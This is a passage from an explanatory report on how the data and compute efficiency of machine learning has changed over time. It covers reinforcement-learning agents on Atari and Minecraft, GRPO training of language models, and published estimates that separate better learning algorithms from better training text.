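| Similar control tasks | Images only | 4 to 9, average 5 |

How fast sample efficiency improves depends heavily on the target score. For a one-legged hopping robot, it doubled every 24 months at a score of 1,000 and every 8 months at a score of 3,000. Dorner considers the figures for control from images the least robust, because that set of tasks dates only from 2018.

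Over the same years, the most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to 48 years. The best median score doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the apparent progress on Atari came from using more experience, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

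### Weaknesses in the estimates

The designers of early Atari agents had little reason to limit simulated play, which is easy to generate, but researchers later made learning from less of it a goal. In 2019 and 2020, researchers retuned Rainbow, a 2017 agent, for scarce data, mainly by updating its network more often. This made it more than ten times as sample-efficient without any new idea. At one doubling every 11 months, a tenfold gain equals about three years of progress.

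The retuning also used more computation, in one version 32 times as much per sample. Dorner doubts that compute explains most of the trend, since other improvements added much less computation and DQN's successors kept the same network size. This argument is weaker for later agents such as BBF, which makes 32 times as many updates per action as DQN, on a much larger network.

The choice of papers may have biased the results too. Dorner searched partly by citation count and chose popular tasks, and a task probably stays popular because people keep making progress on it. A median over 57 games also doesn't show how agents perform on the hardest ones. The sample counts cover only the final training run, not the play developers used while tuning.

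There were also few records to fit. For one Atari target, the score of a 2017 agent called C51, the record changed only once in three years. The doubling time for that target is 1.2, 18 or 43 months, depending on how one fits the curve. Later published agents clearly needed much less experience, but the doubling times measure how fast published results improved, which isn't necessarily how fast the learning algorithms improved.

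### What happened after 2020

Dorner's Atari series is hard to extend because researchers working on data efficiency moved from the full 57 games to the 26 easier ones in Atari 100k, but comparing later systems with DQN gives a rough check. In late 2021, EfficientZero did at least as well as DQN with two hours of play, a five-hundredth of what DQN used. That is nine doublings in a little under seven years, or one about every nine months. BBF roughly matched DQN in 2023, also with two hours of play. Using that date instead gives a doubling time of about 11 months, the same as Dorner's estimate for DQN's score.

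This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Atari 100k fixes play at two hours and 500 is just the ratio between two budgets. An agent that passed DQN's score after one hour would get the same figure. Since 2021, progress on this test could only show up as higher scores, and those have risen slowly.

One forecast failed for this reason. In 2021, an online explanation of EfficientZero predicted that another agent would surpass EfficientZero's data efficiency within 3 to 24 months, with a gain of at least 25% expected early in that period. A little over a year later, its writer graded the prediction as wrong because EfficientZero still held the record. BBF was then only about level with it, and EfficientZero V2 did not raise the mean score by 25% until 2024.

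On DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, progress was also slower than Dorner's average. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than two agents from around 2018 did after a billion. A tenfold saving in five years means that data efficiency doubled every 18 months. The true rate could be faster, because DreamerV3 passed the older agents' scores, or slower, because, as the paper notes, the older agents were not designed to save data.

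Many researchers still aim at goals other than reducing the experience an agent needs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, set a record on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat in randomly generated worlds. Their agent earned 54.0% of the possible reward, compared with 20.6% for the previous best, but it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion. Their stated aim was to find the best use of compute. In their fitted law, the best network size grows as the 0.43 power of compute, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times larger and is trained on 3.7 times as many frames.

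A larger network was not always better, even with more compute. At one intermediate compute budget on Craftax, the smaller of two networks scored higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent was giving up skill at fighting to learn to find its way into a dungeon. This trade needed no extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more frames with the same compute.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

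Atari games are short and mostly simple, whereas getting a diamond in Minecraft takes many steps: the player gathers wood, makes tools, mines stone and iron, smelts the iron, makes a better pickaxe and digs deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent acting at random rarely completes even the first step, because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row.

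OpenAI researchers got past this difficulty with recordings of human play. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained their agent in three stages:

1. They paid people to play for 1,962 hours while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. A network learned from these recordings to work out a player's actions from video alone.
2. They collected 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, kept the 70,000 hours of usable footage, and had that network label the actions. A second network learned to imitate the players.
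3. A smaller version of the second network, after extra training on videos of the early game, practised by reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes.

The last stage was roughly 200,000 hours of play, or more than 20 years. The agent then collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for human players given a similar goal. When Baker and colleagues started the same reinforcement learning from random parameters, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

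DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, by practising inside a world model learned from its own play. It trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days at 20 steps a second, although the paper gives about 100 days of game time. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. They also played an easier version of the game, with simple commands for crafting and blocks that broke more readily.

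Hafner and colleagues trained three older algorithms on the same version of the game for the same 100 million steps. None found a diamond, and their average rewards were 5.1, 6.3 and 7.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. Every agent started from random parameters, so the gap is good evidence that DreamerV3 is a better learner. However, some of its advantage came from extra computation. In tests on other games, it needed less play when its designers enlarged the network or had it revisit each experience more often.

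Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players and released. They taught the agent to imitate the useful parts of these recordings, then let it practise inside the world model. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, using the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

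| Agent | Recorded human play (hours) | Own play (hours) | Episodes with diamonds | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning (2022) | 70,000, plus 1,962 labelled | About 200,000 | Almost 20% | 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | None | About 1,390 | 0.4% | Up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 | None | 0.7% | 60 minutes |

The two Dreamer agents used 100 to 200 times fewer hours than VPT but succeeded roughly 30 to 50 times less often. The agents also had different controls and different amounts of time, so the table does not give a data-efficiency multiplier.

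The Dreamer 4 paper reports that its agent outperforms OpenAI's VPT agent with 100 times less data. The comparison is with VPT before reinforcement learning, when it usually got no further than making sticks. The 100-fold figure also counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. Compared with the 70,000 hours left after filtering, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data.

Dreamer 4 probably benefits from both a better learning method and a better starting point. Its recordings show people who already knew how to find diamonds, so it didn't have to discover the first steps by chance, as DreamerV3 did. But Hafner and colleagues also trained another agent on the same recordings, starting from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on a huge amount of text and images. That agent made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed to get a diamond, in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer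 4. General pretraining worked better than starting from scratch, but learning to predict the game and practising in imagination helped more.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

A language model trained by reinforcement starts with far more knowledge than any of these agents, yet it still makes a great many attempts at each task. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program checks each one, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets a score for how much better it did than the rest of its group:

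advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. Limits on each update keep it from changing the model too much.

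Each attempt gives the model little information. In ordinary training on text, the model is corrected at every token, as *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out. In GRPO, a single reward applies to the whole answer, so the method does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

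Hard tasks therefore take many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries needs 69 attempts for an even chance of one success, while a model that solves it once in 10 needs only 7. Developers also train on the same problems repeatedly. For example, a model that makes 16 attempts at each problem per pass, over 25 passes, attempts each one 400 times, in line with Patel's figure of hundreds or thousands. More attempts can also give a better final model. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a project in which sampling more answers per question contributed to better reasoning.

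Larger models need fewer problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with a training set of more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured L, the share of new problems a model got wrong, and fitted

log L = c − k log D, where k = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, K and N₀ are fitted constants, and c depends on the model's size. A higher k means faster learning. If k is 0.1, ten times as many problems cut the error rate by 21%, and if k is 0.2, they cut it by 37%. Larger models started with fewer errors and had a higher k. But k cannot exceed K, and the gains became small beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

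Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more times. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final error rate, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. A developer could therefore use a twenty-fifth as many problems, which matters when experts have to write them, though the number of attempts would stay the same.

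Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, but it only slightly improved scores in programming and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If this is typical, each new skill needs its own training tasks.

Every model in this experiment was trained with the same method, so the saving came from the larger models' better starting point, whereas Dorner's trend, for all its faults, follows agents that began with random parameters. The ZAYA1-8B report supports the same reading. The model's reinforcement learning was short compared with its earlier training but brought large gains, apparently because it already had most of the abilities and only needed to use them more reliably. The developers didn't test whether imitating worked examples from the same data would have done as well, and they call the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning an open problem.

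Some researchers are trying to improve the learning method itself, for example by dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first is to let the model try a large pool of tasks and discard those where every answer gets the same mark, but the model still has to attempt every task in the pool. The second is to predict each task's difficulty beforehand, so the model doesn't have to attempt the tasks that are dropped.

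Another approach is to bring back a few earlier tasks. In *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), a replay ratio of 0.05 gave the best balance between performance and training time. A higher ratio led to redundant attempts, and a lower one gave the model too little practice on some hard tasks.

These methods could make language models better learners, but no series like Dorner's tracks how fast the methods are improving. A researcher could produce one by training the same starting model with the best method from each year and counting the attempts it needs to reach a fixed score. Comparing each year's newest model with the last would mix gains from these methods with gains from pretraining, which is improving at the same time.

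## The yearly fall in training compute and what it implies for data

Dorner counted how much play an agent needs to reach a fixed score. Researchers in image recognition and language have mostly counted compute instead. If a new method reaches some level of performance with 10^21 operations and an older one needs 3 × 10^21, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Most published figures for "algorithmic progress" are compute-equivalent gains per year. These figures do not measure data efficiency directly, because a method can save compute by needing less text or by spending fewer operations on each token.

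### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in deep learning, and a series of later networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much compute each network needed to match AlexNet's final accuracy, which meant including the correct label in its top five guesses for 79.1% of photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months.

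| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0 needed only about 4 epochs of training, compared with about 90 for AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown describe this reduction as data efficiency. But both networks trained on the full dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that newer networks need fewer images.

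The figure of 44 also depends on details of the training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think 44 is probably an underestimate of progress, because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and their method can't measure the progress that made AlexNet possible. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in three years.

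### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a rate for language models from test results, most of them already published. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from the Chinchilla formula, dropped the floor E because their data could not determine it, and let parameters and tokens become more valuable each year:

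L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and d are the yearly growth rates of "effective parameters" and "effective data". If d were 0.69, for example, a billion tokens would be as useful for training as two billion were a year earlier. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate a + d.

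In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, which later writers usually round to 3. As a check, they also directly compared the compute used by particular earlier models and by later models that matched them. The halving time was 5.9 months for models matching GPT-2 and 14.9 months for those matching Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, so the rate depends on the target, as in Dorner's study.

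Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They are cautious about this number because nothing in their collection shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale.

### What the model implies about data

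The fitted constants give a growth rate for effective parameters, a, of 0.004 / 0.068, or 0.06 a year, and a growth rate for effective data, d, of 0.036 / 0.040, or 0.90 a year. Each year, effective parameters therefore grew by 6% and effective data by a factor of 2.5. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a developer needed about 60% less text each year to reach the same loss, and that almost all of the progress in compute efficiency was progress in data efficiency.

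The evidence for this split is weak. The 95% intervals for both yearly terms include zero, and the two estimates are strongly linked, so when one is high the other is low. If a 2021 model does better than its size and training text would have predicted in 2015, the formula can attribute the improvement to better use of either parameters or data, and the published results don't show which is right. Only the sum is reasonably well determined. In a version of the model with a separate term for transformers, effective data grew 6.7-fold a year while each parameter became 36% less effective every year, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's researchers, also calls the split weak evidence and reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead. The formula also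 can't distinguish improvements in the training text from improvements in how models learn from it.

Even the sum could be badly biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the method treats all models from the same year as equally well designed. If developers with more data also tend to have better methods, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of yearly progress is too low. If developers with less data have the better methods, the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of yearly progress is too high.

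The fitted β of 0.04 suggests the second case. Experiments that keep the method fixed give much higher values, such as the 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula. Since the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill's first estimate is that the published rate is about nine times too high. Compute needs would then halve about every six years, a gain of roughly 12% a year instead of 170%. Ho and colleagues give a different reason for their low exponents. Most of their models used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike.

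Developers do differ in the way Whitfill describes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by up to a factor of 61, while the improvements they all shared amount to a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

An experiment can avoid this problem by training old and new designs on the same text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the transformer then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

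Most components made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network at a manageable scale. A newer optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments) gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 1.44, and different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. Multiplied together, all the separate gains, including the one from replacing older networks with transformers, would give a total of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern network with the older type directly, the gain was only 7.9. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in its original one, so testing components one at a time exaggerates the value of their replacements.

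They then added estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better text and better ways of splitting text into tokens, which they had not tested. This raised the total to about 76, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

Their explanation for the shortfall is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. They trained modern transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, all below 30 million parameters. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was the leading type of language model before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. With C for compute and 1.9 as the floor, the fitted curves are

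transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. The gap keeps widening because the exponents differ. To match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute.

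Extending these curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives most of the missing gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From OpenAI's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

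The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total, and both become more valuable as compute grows.

The total is very uncertain. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, so the curves are extrapolated by four orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the two changes remained the largest contributors in all of these variations.

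### Why the rate depends on the reference model

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary modern transformer stays at a factor of two, which means no progress over time.

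The 63% comes from growing compute. The transformer is a single invention from 2017, but every increase in compute since then has widened its lead over the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a researcher who measures from an old reference model can mistake the growing benefit of one change for a steady supply of new ones. If compute stopped growing, the measured gain would stop growing too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

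Most of the historical gain therefore doesn't predict future savings for a developer who already uses transformers and Chinchilla's rule. Larger training runs will keep increasing the transformer's advantage over an LSTM, but that saves no compute for a developer who wouldn't train an LSTM anyway. Epoch AI finds this account plausible but incomplete, because capabilities improved in roughly the year before its essay without much growth in training compute. It attributes that improvement mainly to better data.

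### Later estimates and what they measure

Newer estimates are mostly higher than threefold a year, partly because they measure something different.

| Source | What the comparison holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy in image recognition | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, measured from an LSTM | 2.1-fold |
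| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score, for the most capable models | 6-fold |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Benchmark score, for the cheapest model to reach it | 16- to 60-fold |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assume that the score equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold,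 and the full range is from 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they are the most capable, gives 9-fold.

The highest figures describe how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the least training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each of a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the writer's judgement of the data for each score was about 60-fold. The writer's overall expectation is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

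In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall in training compute ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across individual series. The steepest series starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less about a week later, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. A commenter also noted that later models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with longer computation when answering.

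Later developers also catch up faster because they can learn from earlier models. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold, but only if we exclude the compute and text used to train BERT.

Epoch AI guesses that the total rate, including training after pretraining, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Some of the agreement between published figures is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the 6-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the 7½-month figure comes from the falling price of running models, which depends on training only indirectly. The 2024 estimate is still in use.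 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the 8.4-month figure among its four measures of efficiency, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study.

### From a compute gain to a data gain

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters used on each token times the number of training tokens. Suppose an old method trains a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. The new method has cut the product of parameters and tokens to a third, and any combination of changes in the two that does this gives the same compute-equivalent gain.

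| How the new method saves compute | Parameters | Tokens | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters only | 23 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| Fewer of both, equally | 40 billion | 0.81 trillion | 1.7 |
| Fewer tokens only | 70 billion | 0.47 trillion | 3 |

In the first row, the threefold gain saves no tokens. The mixture-of-experts model from *Towards Greater Leverage* is an example, because its sevenfold compute gain came entirely from using fewer parameters on each token. The middle row is a reasonable guess for the change from LSTMs to transformers. If both types do best at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the 29-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments is equivalent to using about √29, or 5.4, times fewer tokens.

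A compute gain can even increase the amount of text needed, as the change from OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's did. With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' version of OpenAI's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. Using DeepMind's original constants, the part of its loss above the floor is

406.4 / (5.0 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (4.3 × 10^10)^0.28 = 0.094 + 0.433 = 0.527

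Under Chinchilla's rule, the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has 3.2 billion parameters and is trained on 183 billion tokens. Training it takes 3.5 × 10^21 operations, which gives the 3.7-fold saving in their reconstruction, but uses more than four times as much text. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute saving is 2.4-fold and the text still increases about threefold. The switch to Chinchilla's rule, one of the two changes behind most of the reconstructed progress, therefore made language models less data-efficient.

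The opposite also happens, as with Mandal and colleagues' ensembles, which used far more compute to save data.

A developer can still use lower compute requirements to save data. If each parameter takes a third as much compute to train, the developer can make the model three times larger without using more compute per token. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, starting from a compute-optimal model, this multiplies the size term by 3^(−0.3478), or 0.68. The data term can then be a third larger for the same loss, so the model needs 2.2 times fewer tokens. Total compute falls by a factor of 2.2, instead of 3 if the model stayed the same size. In single-pass training, the data saving has the same sevenfold limit as with any other increase in size.

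Converting a yearly fall in training compute into a yearly fall in data requires knowing what share of progress comes from better use of data, and estimates of that share differ widely. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image classification, found that more than 75% of progress came from better use of compute and a minority from better use of data. If better use of data accounted for a quarter of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a log scale, the data needed would fall by a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3, each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for language models give a yearly factor of 2.5. Over five years, the data needed would fall about 4-fold at the first rate and about 90-fold at the second.

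## Better training text or better learners

Training text improved over the same years as training methods, and published rates of progress usually combine the two. Epoch AI, for example, counts both as "software progress". A developer who reaches the same performance with less text may have a better learner, better text or both. Training old and new models on both old and new text can separate the two effects.

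### Old and new models on old and new text

Patel and Han ran this experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. A recipe covers the network's design, starting values, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a far larger scrape of the web with more sophisticated methods, such as training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model.

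Patel and Han trained models from scratch with up to 10^19 operations, choosing the best model size for each compute budget. The largest budget suits about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens by Chinchilla's rule. They compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
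| Newer text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of these two gains | 44 | 1.88 |
| Newer text and recipe together, as measured | about 15 | 1.57 |

Patel and Han calculated the yearly rate of 1.57 by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text. Over six years, that rate compounds to a gain of about 15. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44 (1.88 a year), so the two improvements together produce only about a third of their product.

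This appears to conflict with Patel and Han's finding that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at a slightly smaller budget, and found that the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, they ran each combination only once, and a good fit across the whole grid doesn't rule out a large shortfall in the newest pair. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the newest pair matches the baseline at a much smaller budget, where each improvement may help less.

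On a log scale, newer text accounts for about two thirds of the gain. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same, the 12-fold compute gain would mean about 3.5 times fewer tokens, and the 3.7-fold gain 1.9 times fewer. The learner's data efficiency would then have improved by only about 12% a year.

These runs were tiny, and at the frontier the gain from models could be higher than 3.7 and the gain from text lower than 12.0. Many changes to model recipes keep large training runs stable or make long passages practical to process, but do little for a small model. Patel and Han think such changes were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all. Careful selection of text may matter less for large models. A small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may do better with a bigger, messier collection than with dozens of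 passes through a clean one.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that this kind of text helps little with questions in ordinary English. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from newer text being closer to what the benchmarks test.

### Patel's wider claim

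In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in the last few years. He thinks developers have mostly made the data broader and better. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this, because it uses compute to find correct solutions and then trains the model to predict them.

One of Patel's arguments is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect training data by querying a public model, but can't see its training settings or small changes to its design. If those hidden details drove progress, he argues, catching up would be harder.

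The argument shows that data is enough to pass on a capability, but not that data originally produced it. If a company invented a learner that needed half as much text, its competitors could copy much of the new model's capability by training on its answers. Training methods also spread quickly. Contestants in a public speed contest introduced an optimiser called Muon in October 2024, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

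### Byrnes on what counts as algorithmic progress

Byrnes also thinks the learning algorithm has improved slowly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he divides the changes since 2018 into five groups:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, including Chinchilla's correction, Byrnes estimates a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3-fold for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2-fold for everything they left out.
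- **Longer passages.** New designs let models handle much more text at once. Byrnes considers this important but doesn't know how to quantify it.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This can save a lot of money, but it has a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Better data.** This includes examples by paid experts, better filtering and text from stronger models.
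- **New abilities.** Training on human feedback, long reasoning and image input are hard to express as efficiency gains.

Only the learning-algorithm group bears directly on how much a network learns from a given text, and some of its gain saves only compute.

Byrnes checked this account against the falling cost of matching GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who wrote nanochat, said that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that nanochat now beats it for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and better text (8-fold). He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

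Byrnes tentatively concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows with the data and hardware they have. If so, a learner with anything like human data efficiency would need a different approach, as he expects.

Hans Gundlach, who led the work on the origins of algorithmic progress, warns in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) against giving text quality too much credit. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with fewer than 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, while the original may have processed 100 billion. But OpenAI probably made about ten passes through a small collection, and trained the smallest model for much longer than Chinchilla's rule recommends. A larger collection of the same quality, used better, would have removed much of the difference. Gundlach suspects that quality alone reduced the tokens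 needed by a factor of 2 to 4. Patel and Han's result implies a reduction of about 3.5 times, which is within this range.

### What better text saves

Suppose a network needs 7 billion tokens of old text to reach some score, but only 2 billion tokens of newer text. The developer trains on 5 billion fewer tokens and pays for less compute. But the network, its starting values and the rule that adjusts its parameters may be exactly the same as before. If so, the network has not become a better learner, and it would still need 7 billion tokens of the old text. Similarly, a student can learn calculus faster from a good textbook than from random web pages without becoming a better learner.

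The count of training tokens also omits the text that a filter discards. If a filter keeps one page in ten, someone has to collect 20 billion tokens to supply the 2 billion. In that case, the text used for training has fallen 3.5-fold, but the text collected has almost tripled. This makes little difference to a developer who can download the whole web cheaply. It matters more in a comparison with children, who learn from unfiltered surroundings.

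When a learner selects its own training text, that selection is part of how it learns. People choose what to read and which parts to focus on, and a network could likewise use its own errors to select passages to train on. If it then needed less text from the same collection to learn as much, that would be evidence of a better learning method.

Better selection can also reduce the need for training text only so far. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so each new filter selects from much the same pages. Text from experts or other models could add to this supply, but Patel and Han didn't test either.

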